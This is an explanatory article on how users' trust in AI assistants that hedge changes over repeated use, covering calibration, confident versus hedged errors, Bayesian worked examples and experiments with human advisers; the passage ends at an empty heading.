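# How trust in an AI assistant that hedges changes over repeated use

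## Hedges, track records and the three questions

Some answers from AI assistants such as chatbots include a signal of how likely they are to be right. A person who uses the same assistant many times can compare those signals with what turned out to be true. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study whether this comparison leads people to pay more or less attention to the signals over time, and what happens to their trust when an answer that sounded certain proves wrong.

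Suppose a woman asks an assistant ten questions over a month. It answers seven without hedging, saying for example that the museum is open on Mondays, the recipe takes 200 grams of flour, and the drive takes three hours. It hedges the other three, with answers such as "I think the form is due on the 31st" or "that is probably a sparrowhawk". In the third week she goes to the museum on a Monday and finds it closed.

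The qualifications are hedges, or wordings that signal that the speaker may be wrong. Hedges differ in strength. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took phrases that nine publicly available language models produced most often and grouped them by how much certainty they express. Weakeners such as "it could be" express doubt, strengtheners such as "undoubtedly it's" express certainty, and phrases such as "I believe it's" and "likely it's" fall in between. Weakeners and the middle group are both hedges because they leave room for error. Readers disagree about how much room each phrase leaves. Zhou and colleagues cite older research in which each person interpreted such phrases consistently, but different people interpreted them very differently.

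Some systems instead show a confidence score, their own estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Anyone who keeps count can check these scores against results. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated assistant makes claims at 80%, 80% of them are right. An assistant is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. Calibration describes many answers taken together. Suppose the assistant had shown 90% beside each of the seven plain answers, and all but the museum answer had been right. Six out of seven is about 86%, which is close to the claim, so one closed museum does not show that the assistant is overconfident. An assistant that was always right at 90% would also be badly calibrated, because it would be underconfident.

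The assistant's track record is the ten answers in order, each with its stated confidence and whether it was right. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the entries of such a record by whether confidence was high or low and whether the answer was right or wrong. A confident error, a wrong answer given with high stated confidence, can lead the user to act on something false, as it did at the museum. A hedged error, a wrong answer given with low or moderate confidence, does less damage if she heeds the hedge and looks the matter up. When a right answer is hedged, she can spend time checking something that was already correct.

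She also sees only part of the record. At the museum door she got outcome feedback, meaning she learned after her decision whether the answer was right. Nobody told her whether the bird was a sparrowhawk. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) depend on the difference between getting this feedback and not getting it.

### Trust and reliance

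Trust is the user's belief that the assistant will be right. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, makes the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour.

Trust and reliance usually move together, but they don't have to. After the museum, the woman trusts the assistant less. Late the same evening she still asks it when the last bus leaves and walks to the stop at the time it gave, because she has nobody else to ask. A week later she firmly believes its answer about her tax return but phones the tax office anyway, because a mistake would cost her several hundred pounds. Philosophers call the first case "reliance without trust", and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023)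 uses it to show that the concepts are separate. The interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) include a real example. Students thought human teaching staff knew the subject better but turned more readily to AI, partly because asking a person was socially harder.

When people in an experiment go on accepting an assistant's answers after a bad error, they may still trust it, or they may have no better option. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, makes the general point that rating scales are a poor measure of behaviour and records of behaviour are a poor measure of attitudes. Researchers therefore need both kinds of data to draw conclusions about both trust and behaviour.

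### Three questions about change

As the woman keeps using the assistant, with the museum in mind, the effects of hedges could fade or strengthen. They could fade because people learn to dismiss repeated warnings without reading them. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) raises this worry about on-screen prompts that ask professionals to think before they accept an AI's suggestion, and it may apply to "I think" and "probably" too. The effects could strengthen if she notices that hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones, which would give her a reason to attend to hedges that she lacked on the first day. Much therefore depends on the assistant's track record. If hedged answers are right as often as plain ones, it would be sensible for her to ignore the hedges.

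A single confident error could reduce a person's trust in everything the assistant produces, only in its plain answers, or only in its answers about opening hours. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) separates two components of trust. Baseline trust is how far a person believes the assistant whatever confidence it states, and confidence sensitivity is how far that belief shifts when the stated confidence shifts. If only the woman's baseline trust falls, she can still learn something from a hedge. If her sensitivity also falls, she begins to treat plain and hedged answers alike, and hedges become less useful to her for judging answers.

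The last question is whether trust comes back after an error. It could return through later good answers alone, which is recovery, or after a deliberate act meant to restore it, such as an apology or an explanation, which is repair. To study recovery, researchers have to observe trust after the error without intervening. To study repair, they have to compare people who received an apology or explanation with people who saw the same error and received neither, since some trust might have returned anyway. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reports that research on trust in automated systems has been moving towards questions of this kind, after early work that mostly measured trust once, before or after an experiment.

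### Why a one-session average cannot answer them

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call the older approach a snapshot. They object that two people can have equal trust when the snapshot is taken while one is gaining confidence in the system and the other is losing it. An average over a whole session has a similar defect, as an invented example shows. Two people each ask ten questions and rate their trust from 0 to 100 after learning whether each answer was right. Each person gets only one confident wrong answer, but at a different point in the session.

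| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at question 2 | 60 | **30** | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 51 |
| Error at question 9 | 45 | 48 | 50 | 53 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 65 | **35** | 37 | 51 |

The averages are identical, and so is the 30-point drop at the error. But the person with the early error was back at her starting level by question 8 and ended above it, while the person with the late error had one question left to recover. A questionnaire at the end would be no better than the average. It would record 70 for the early error and 37 for the late one, and a reader might conclude that the assistants differed in quality, when both were right nine times out of ten.

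Averages also hide how the effect of hedges changes over a session. Suppose a hedge makes people 20 percentage points less likely to accept an answer at the start of a session, and the effect shrinks steadily to zero by the end. The session average is 10 points. It would also be 10 points if the effect were constant at 10, or if people ignored hedges at first and steadily learned to heed them until the effect reached 20. These are the three possible answers to the question about hedges, and one cannot tell from the average which is right. Zhou and colleagues trace the habit of averaging to an assumption in calibration research that one can judge each exchange between a person and a model independently of the others. That assumption is plainly false for someone who recently found a museum closed.

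### What a study of change needs

Such a study needs many rounds, each with one question, one answer and one decision. It needs enough rounds before the error for the person to form a settled view, and enough afterwards for trust to return if it is going to. Yang and colleagues ran 40 rounds, and Li and Steyvers ran 50.

The researcher also has to know the assistant's record, meaning which answers were right, how much confidence it expressed in each, and when the errors occurred. The surest way is to set all this in advance. In an early example from 1992, described by Yang and colleagues, the engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pumps and heater they could control by hand or leave on automatic. A pump failed on rounds 26 and 40. Because every participant met the faults at the same points, the pump failure was an obvious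 candidate for the cause if trust fell at round 26.

A study has to measure trust in every round to keep the order of events in the data, as Yang and colleagues did in their own experiment. Participants studied 150 pictures and then saw pairs of pictures, one of which they had studied. In each round they picked one from memory, read the recommendation of an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was right, and marked their trust in the aid on a line running from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". Subtracting each mark from the next gives the change in trust that followed each piece of advice. The aid only recommended left or right and gave no sign of confidence, so the experiment can show how much trust falls after an error, but not how confident and hedged errors compare.

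A study also needs a comparison group that goes through the same rounds without the error. Trust drifts as people get used to the task or tire of it, and subtracting the rating after an error from the rating before it can't separate that drift from the error's effect. In the invented example, the person who met the late error had been gaining about three points a question. Without the error she would probably have stood near 68 after question 9, so the error lowered her trust by about 33 points, more than the 30-point fall in her ratings. In a group whose trust was already sinking, the same subtraction would overstate the error's effect.

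Studies of this question mainly use four measures of trust. The simplest is acceptance, the share of rounds in which a person takes the assistant's answer when she could have rejected it or looked the matter up. The second is a bet, in which she stakes money on her judgement of whether the answer is right, as in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game. The third is a trust rating, in which she marks her belief in the assistant on a scale. In the fourth, she gives her own answer, sees the assistant's, and may then change hers. When the answers are numbers, researchers often report the "weight of advice", which is how far she moves toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between it and her first answer. Someone who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of one half.

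Researchers use ratings and bets to measure trust, and acceptance and changed answers to measure reliance. All of these measures are imperfect. A person who accepts the assistant's answer may already have held the same view, which is why 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had participants answer first, at least in some of their experiments. But most of those studies score each decision separately, and the reviewers list change in reliance over time among the things that researchers have seldom measured. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also notes that there is no agreed way to measure reliance across repeated interactions.

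### Short sessions and simulated assistants

Almost all the evidence on the three questions comes from single sessions with simulated assistants, where a script sets in advance whether each answer is right and what confidence is shown with it. Simulation is less common in research on AI advice generally, and only 7 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used it. Experiments on confident errors use it because researchers can't rely on a working model to make a mistake at a chosen point with a chosen confidence, such as a wrong answer in round 11 shown with 95% confidence. Simulation lets researchers control the assistant's record, but it leaves out the variety of a real assistant's mistakes, some of which users would spot at once and others they would fully believe.

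*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a session as an uninterrupted period in which a person converses with a chatbot. The sessions in these experiments are short. Half of Li and Steyvers's participants finished the instructions and all 50 rounds in about nine minutes. Outside the laboratory, around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults report using AI every day, according to surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), and their questions come hours or weeks apart. Mitchell and colleagues argue that elapsed time changes what a sequence of events means. For example, a user who mentions signs of depression ten times in one conversation may be curious, but the same mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may be a warning. Trust may well depend on spacing too. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that long gaps between uses, like those between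 searches, could dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust, but their own experiment had no gaps and could not test this.

Running the experiment for a month would partly close this gap, but participants drop out of long studies, and those who stay know that researchers are reading their conversations. Logs of ordinary use avoid both problems, but private companies hold most of them, and researchers don't control which users see errors, so a fall in trust after a bad answer could have some other cause.

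## What one confident error should cost: a calculation

To judge whether someone overreacts to a confident error, researchers need a standard for how far that person's trust should fall. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one turns them back into a probability, so odds of 4 become 4/5, or 80%.

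When new evidence bears on two possibilities, the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing that evidence if the first is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the second is true. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* gives the new odds as the old odds times this ratio. Suppose a man thinks it 25% likely that it rained overnight, which is odds of 1/3. He sees a wet pavement, which he would expect 90% of the time after rain and 10% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 9, so his odds rise to 3 and his belief in rain to 75%. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

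### One error and the successes that undo it

The same steps work for an assistant's record. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) models trust this way, as a person's belief about which of several possible kinds of system she is using. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

A user thinks her assistant is either well calibrated or overconfident. When it sounds certain, it is right 95% of the time if it is well calibrated and 70% of the time if it is overconfident. She thinks it is 80% likely to be well calibrated, so she expects its next confident answer to be right with probability 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

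Then a confident answer turns out to be wrong. A well-calibrated assistant gets 5% of its confident answers wrong and an overconfident one gets 30% wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.30, or 1/6. The user's odds that the assistant is well calibrated fall from 4 to 2/3, which lowers the probability from 80% to 40%. She now expects the next confident answer to be right 80% of the time.

Each later confident answer that proves right multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Six in a row multiply them by about 6.2, just enough to cancel the error.

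| Confident successes since the error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the assistant is well calibrated | 40% | 48% | 55% | 62% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Expected accuracy of the next confident answer | 80% | 82% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 89% | 90% |

The woman who found the museum closed got seven plain answers, and six were right. If she had started at 80% and learned all seven outcomes, she would have ended the month at 81%. It doesn't matter when the museum answer came, because multiplying in a different order gives the same result. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) call this property path independence in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. If two people start with the same beliefs and see the same outcomes in a different order, but end up with different levels of trust, at least one of them is departing from the rule.

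### Why a large loss can be rational

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, a claim known as the asymmetry principle. Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food for *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), and also found that negative events moved trust more than positive ones. This asymmetry need not be a bias, because the user in the example shows it while following Bayes' rule exactly.

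Just before a confident answer, she sees a 90% chance that it will be right, which would raise her belief from 80% to 84.4%, and a 10% chance that it will be wrong, which would lower it to 40%. The possible drop is nine times the possible rise, but the rise is nine times as likely, so her expected belief stays at 80%. It has to, because if she expected the next answer to lower her trust on average, she would already have reason to trust the assistant less. So whenever a person expects errors to be rarer than successes, one error must lower their trust by more than one success raises it.

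A user's trust can therefore recover slowly without her holding a grudge. On these numbers, she is right to still be wary after three good answers. After ten, her belief should have reached 93%, and continued wariness would need another explanation.

How far her trust falls also depends on what she believed beforehand. A user who was 99% sure the assistant was well calibrated would drop only to 94%, while one who was 50% sure would drop to 14%. Both would still need six successes to return to their starting points, because the multipliers are the same for everyone considering the same two possibilities.

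A confident error should also reduce trust more when a well-calibrated assistant would rarely make one. Suppose that a well-calibrated assistant is right 99% of the time when it sounds certain, and the overconfident one is still right 70% of the time. One error then lowers the user's belief that her assistant is well calibrated from 80% to 12%, and she needs ten successes to return to 80%. If the well-calibrated assistant is right only 80% of the time, the same error lowers her belief to 73%, and she needs about three successes.

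The effect of an error on belief depends on how rare the error is under one possibility relative to the other, not on its overall rarity. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) treats this as characteristic of a person who fully trusts her account of how the evidence arises. Her new belief stays the same even if the evidence becomes far rarer, provided that it does so in the same proportion under every possibility. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant makes one confident error in 200 answers and an overconfident one makes six. The ratio is still 1/6, so her belief that the assistant is well calibrated still falls from 80% to 40%. But each success is now very weak evidence, since both assistants are almost always right, and she needs about seventy successes to return to 80%. Meanwhile, the probability she gives to the next confident answer being right has fallen only from 99% to 98%.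 She could therefore reasonably suspect the assistant for months while accepting nearly everything it produces.

The asymmetry can also run the other way, with a success counting for more than a failure. Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, found that people judging others give more weight to behaviour they think is rare. Bad acts therefore count heavily in judgements of morality, and good performances count heavily in judgements of ability. Similarly, if a strong assistant solves 30% of very hard problems and a weak one solves 5%, a success multiplies the odds that the assistant is strong by 6, while a failure divides them by only 1.36, the reverse of the first example. People might easily forgive an assistant's ordinary errors, which are errors of ability, but a confident error is harder to forgive because a competent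 source should rarely be wrong when it claims to be certain.

It is less clear whether people reliably show these asymmetries. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* reports "little evidence" of them in its subtitle. For AI advice, Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to their participants' choices. In that model, baseline trust adjusts faster after errors than after successes when the AI is overconfident, which is the direction expected from the calculation.

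### What a hedged answer can teach

Now suppose the wrong answer began with "I think", and that hedged answers are right 60% of the time if the assistant is well calibrated and 50% of the time if it is overconfident. The likelihood ratio for a hedged error is then 0.40/0.50, or 0.8, so belief that the assistant is well calibrated falls only from 80% to 76%.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page on the log-odds form, recommends taking logarithms to compare the strength of different pieces of evidence, because the updates then add instead of multiplying. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is one doubling of the odds.

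| Outcome | Odds multiplied by | Change in doublings | Belief moves from 80% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer, right | 1.36 | +0.44 | 84% |
| Confident answer, wrong | 0.17 | −2.58 | 40% |
| Hedged answer, right | 1.20 | +0.26 | 83% |
| Hedged answer, wrong | 0.80 | −0.32 | 76% |

It takes about eight hedged errors in a row to do the damage of one confident error.

Hedging protects the assistant's reputation but gives the user little evidence about whether the assistant is well calibrated. If it is, a confident answer adds an average of 0.29 doublings to her odds in favor of good calibration, counting both successes and errors, while a hedged answer adds 0.03. Raising her confidence from 80% to 95% takes roughly eight confident answers or 77 hedged ones. If hedged answers were right equally often whether or not the assistant was well calibrated, no number of them would change her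 belief.

A confident error also affects how she should read later hedges. Before the error, she expected confident answers to be right 90% of the time and hedged ones 58%. Afterwards, she expects 80% and 54%. Her trust in confident answers falls more, so the gap narrows from 32 points to 26. A hedge should still matter to her, but a little less than before.

### When the model behind the assistant may have changed

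So far, a museum error from January counts as much as one from yesterday. That is right only if the assistant has stayed the same. A company can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the name or the screen, and the old record is then about a system the user no longer has.

Suppose her belief is 40% after the error, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has since switched to a new model. If she would start at 80% with a new model, her belief should now be 60%, halfway between the two. By the same reasoning, if the old model had earned a belief of 95%, that belief would fall to 87.5%. If she thinks one company's models tend to share faults, her starting belief about the new model should be closer to her belief about the old one.

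Often she won't know when a change happened. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) works out the best rule for a simpler case, in which a source can switch between two states at any step with a fixed probability, called the hazard rate. Before each new piece of evidence, the rule moves the old belief towards even odds, then adds the new evidence in log odds as usual. With a hazard rate of zero, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with a rate of one half, only the latest evidence counts. Rates in between limit how certain the observer can be. If there is a 5% chance of a switch at each step, no run of successes can make her more than 95% sure about the source before the next answer arrives. The order of the evidence also matters, because the effect of a recent error has had less time to fade than that of an old one.

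People seem able to do something like this. In one experiment by Glaze and colleagues, participants saw a star on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it. The source switched at rates that changed from block to block, and participants weren't told the rates. Their choices implied estimates that followed the true rates closely but imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.72. The task involved thousands of quick perceptual judgements, so it is only weak evidence that someone who asks an assistant three questions a week discounts its record sensibly.

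### Where the illustration is too simple

The user in the example considers only two possibilities, that the assistant is right 95% of the time when it sounds certain or that it is right 70% of the time, and both may be wrong. If the true rate is 85%, the evidence from correct answers and the evidence from errors almost cancel out. After several hundred answers she would probably be nearly certain of one of her two rates, and which one would depend on luck.

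A running tally avoids this problem. In the version that Biswas and colleagues use, a person begins with an expected accuracy and a number of imaginary past answers that shows how firmly she holds it. Real answers are then added to the imaginary ones. Someone who expects 90% accuracy and starts with ten imaginary answers has nine successes and one failure. After a real error she has nine successes out of eleven, so her expected accuracy falls to 82%. If she had started with fifty imaginary answers, it would fall only to 88%. In both cases she needs nine more successes to return to 90%, so a large loss and a slow recovery do not depend on the choice of two possibilities. To keep confident and hedged answers apart, however, she would need two tallies, and she would learn nothing about one kind of answer from an error in the other.

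The user in this calculation also learns every outcome, which real users often don't. It is disputed whether a person can rationally adjust her trust in a source by checking its claims against her own opinions, and simulations of people who do so in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) produced some very bad results. Even when outcomes are available, an error can stop a user from learning more of them, because someone who gives up on an assistant no longer sees the good answers that would have changed her mind. *Trusting* (2024), a mathematical study of a Bayesian learner who repeatedly decides whether to trust an institution, derives the probability that she stops at some point. An experiment reported in *Psychological Science* found a related effect between people. Participants who learned whether a stranger was trustworthy only if they chose to trust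 were more cynical than those who learned it whether or not they trusted.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally costly. Suppose that checking an answer takes £5 worth of the user's time and a wrong answer would cost her £40. At 90% expected accuracy, accepting without checking costs £4 on average, so she should accept. At 80% it costs £8, so she should check. For a tax return, where a mistake would cost £300, she should check at either accuracy. The error lowers her trust by the same amount for every question but changes her reliance only for some.

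### Comparing people with the benchmark

Biswas and colleagues compared 240 people's trust ratings with the tally. Each participant completed ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. In each round they saw a scripted AI answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one success or one error, and used the replies to estimate how firmly they held their opening belief. Ratings moved in the same direction as the Bayesian answer, but only about half as far. The study did not compare confident errors with hedged ones, so the result concerns errors in general.

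Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with an opening rating 3 to 4 points higher in the next. The researchers expected rational users to start afresh with each task, which is right only if an assistant's accuracy at grammar is unrelated to its accuracy at travel planning. A user who suspects that an assistant is overconfident at every task has good reason to carry over some of her belief.

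The finding that people move half as far as they should also needs care. In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers reanalyzed the data and found that 67.3% of the ratings did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved by about 95% of the Bayesian amount. The researchers warn against concluding that people are nearly perfect learners, since the second figure leaves out the unchanged ratings. An unchanged rating doesn't prove that nothing was learned, either. In the tally that starts at 90%, weighted as if it came from ten answers, a success raises expected accuracy by less than one point and an error lowers it by eight. A person who followed the rule exactly but answered in round numbers would leave her rating alone after the success and lower it after the error, so her trust would look easier to destroy than to build.

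## Experiments with human advisers who were confident and wrong

Before AI assistants were in wide use, psychologists had found that listeners mostly believe people who sound certain, a tendency they call the confidence heuristic. According to Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, people are confident when they know they are right, and their confidence makes them persuasive. The heuristic is only as reliable as the link between confidence and knowledge. *Trust is a two way street*, a paper on what makes advisers persuasive, cites research that found little or no relation between the two, and other research in which advisers deliberately overstated their confidence to gain influence.

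### Witnesses caught in a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested what happens when a listener catches a confident speaker in an error. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also made a mistake, saying that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim did.

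Readers found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony contained no mistake, but less credible when they saw the mistake. The experiment found no clear difference in guilty verdicts between a prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted uncertainty and a confident one who made none. With only about 12 readers for each version, though, it was too small to detect one reliably.

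In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness over the uncertain one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible. That mistake had nothing to do with the accident, so the loss of trust spread from one subject to another. If people treat assistants the same way, a mistake about the closed museum could make a user doubt an answer about her tax return.

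Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. Participants believed witnesses who had been confident when they were right and hesitant when they were wrong. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. The researchers call this pattern good calibration, but they use the term loosely enough that a listener can judge it from two or three statements.

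In a doctoral dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, Tenney (2011) tested the "presumption of calibration" in five experiments. Tenney argues that people start by assuming that a speaker knows what she does and doesn't know, so her confidence persuades them until they see evidence against that assumption. In one experiment, observers valued self-knowledge and not just modesty, which suggests that a speaker who hedged everything would not earn the same credit as one who hedged only when unsure.

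In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged five and six paid attention to how confident speakers were and how often they were right, but only the adults marked down speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

### Five wrong answers in a row

Participants in the witness experiments read about invented strangers, and nothing depended on whether they judged well. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), participants used an adviser's answers repeatedly, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a $100 prize.

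In the first study, 184 people, nearly all students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. After each estimate, the participant read advice that gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, such as 65%, then revised the estimate and learned the true weight. Participants had good reason to listen, because the researchers had told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture.

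The researchers gave each participant a fictional adviser whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and who was either right or wrong in all of the first five rounds. Wrong advice was off by two to four bands. In the next five rounds, the advice was always right but came without a confidence level, and participants no longer learned the true weight. They then rated six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor" and "I liked my advisor", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score. A second study repeated the first five rounds with new participants, 120 of whom also learned each time how far off the adviser had been.

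| Adviser in the first five rounds | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confident, always right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| 30% confident, always right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| 30% confident, always wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| 95% confident, always wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In both studies, high confidence lowered the score of the adviser who was wrong by about 0.6 points. It raised the score of the adviser who was right by 0.33 points in the first study but did not reliably raise it in the second.

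The Bayesian benchmark also predicts that confidence should hurt a wrong adviser more than it helps a right one. An adviser who is right 95% of the time would miss five in a row about once in three million attempts, while one who is right 30% of the time would do so about once in six. The modest adviser who was always right also did far better than the 30% they stated, since an adviser who is right 30% of the time would get five in a row right only about once in 400 attempts, but participants hardly punished this mismatch. Sah and colleagues conclude that accuracy may matter more than calibration when an adviser sounds unsure.

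In the first study, the adviser's confidence made no detectable difference to how far participants followed the advice, even when the adviser was wrong. Participants moved 84% of the way towards the advice of advisers who started out right, and 54% of the way towards the advice of those who started out wrong. Confident errors therefore reduced trust in the adviser more than hedged errors did, but didn't detectably reduce reliance any further. Sah and colleagues suggest that their measure of influence may have been noisier than the ratings, or that ratings capture conscious opinions while behaviour also reflects influences that people don't notice.

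The researchers had told participants that the adviser had seen more of each person than they had. This may explain why the figure was as high as 54% for advisers who had started with five wrong answers, and 50% even during those five rounds.

These results come from an extreme case, with five errors in a row and a 65-point gap between the two levels of confidence. People may not notice smaller overstatements. Sah and colleagues discuss a 2004 experiment by Price and Stone in which two advisers predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. Both always predicted the same direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but one stated 15 points more confidence than the other. Participants saw the results and still preferred the more confident adviser. Twenty-four rounds are too few to reveal a gap of that size reliably. An adviser who claims 80% confidence but is right 65% of the time would get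 about 16 of 24 answers right, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time would do that badly or worse about 9% of the time.

### When checking costs something

The second study had 377 participants, and the researchers varied how much each could learn about the adviser. One group got free feedback, another got none, and a third could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket. A perfect estimate earned two tickets.

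Without feedback, participants rated right and wrong advisers as equally accurate. Participants with confident advisers gave them somewhat higher credibility ratings than participants with hesitant advisers gave theirs (3.54 against 3.20), and moved 93% of the way towards their advice, compared with 60%. The presumption of calibration was only partial in the ratings, because a confident adviser who was right scored 4.41 when participants could see the results and 3.54 when they couldn't. It was close to complete in behaviour, because participants moved 89% of the way towards that adviser's advice without feedback and 84% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

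In the group that could pay, 44% bought feedback at least once. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was hesitant and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often they bought it. Declining was often sensible, since feedback cost one ticket, a photograph could earn at most two, and no more than five photographs were left. But confidence cut checking by more than half, so people were less likely to discover a confident adviser's errors.

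Participants who never bought feedback followed confident advisers about twice as much as hesitant ones (83% versus 42%). Those who bought it followed both about equally. Sah and colleagues caution that participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

### Advisers met over hundreds of rounds

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied a much longer record of advice. In each of the 500 rounds of their first experiment, 46 people briefly saw two boxes of dots and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71% of the time. On most rounds, after the participant answered and stated a confidence level, one of four virtual advisers, shown as a photograph, gave an opinion aloud in words such as "I'm sure" or "I think". The participant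 could then change the answer. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, which told them the right answer because there were only two boxes. The other half heard no tone.

Each adviser appeared 100 times and said "I'm sure" half of the time, so none could win trust just by sounding certain more often. They differed in how often they were right and in how well their wording predicted it:

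| Adviser, per ten rounds | "I'm sure", right | "I'm sure", wrong | "I think", right | "I think", wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, calibrated | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Accurate, uncalibrated | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Inaccurate, calibrated | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Inaccurate, uncalibrated | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The two accurate advisers each made 20 mistakes in 100 rounds, and the two inaccurate ones each made 40. Calibrated advisers hedged all of their mistakes, while uncalibrated advisers made half of theirs with confidence. Participants rated each adviser after every 100 rounds, and they rated calibrated advisers as more competent than uncalibrated ones and accurate advisers as more competent than inaccurate ones. An adviser could therefore keep more of people's trust, without making fewer errors, by hedging the wrong answers and being sure of more of the right ones.

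The tone made no detectable difference to these ratings, and Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people can learn how good an adviser is without being told the answers. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall result, because among the 23 people who heard no tone, the differences between advisers were in the same direction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ratings also didn't change notably over the session, so people had probably formed their views by the first rating, after 20 meetings with each adviser, and the experiment can't show how those views developed.

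### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Someone who never learns the right answer can still judge an adviser by whether they agreed and how sure she was of her own answer. If she was certain, an adviser who disagreed was almost surely wrong, but she can infer very little from disagreement when she was guessing. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

The arithmetic shows why her own confidence matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, she is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The table applies this formula to advisers who are right 80% and 60% of the time.

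| Chance that she is right | Agreement with the 80% adviser | Agreement with the 60% adviser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 51% | 2 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 95% | 77% | 59% | 18 points |

When a person is nearly guessing, she agrees with both advisers about equally often and can hardly tell them apart. When she is nearly certain, her rates of agreement with the two differ by almost the full 20 points that separate their accuracy. She therefore learns most by giving more weight to rounds in which she was sure. If she counts all agreements equally, she will underrate both advisers, because they will sometimes be right when she is wrong.

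The method fails when the person judging the answer is confident but wrong. If the woman who asked about the bird was wrongly sure it was a kestrel, she would mark the assistant down for a good answer.

Agreement is a poor guide to an adviser's accuracy when the adviser and the person being advised make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same news. An adviser who repeated a person's first answer would always agree with her but be right no more often than she was. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in two further experiments by making the advice depend on participants' first answers. They report that, without feedback, participants' stated trust followed how often an adviser agreed with them, not how often the adviser was right.

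### From people to machines

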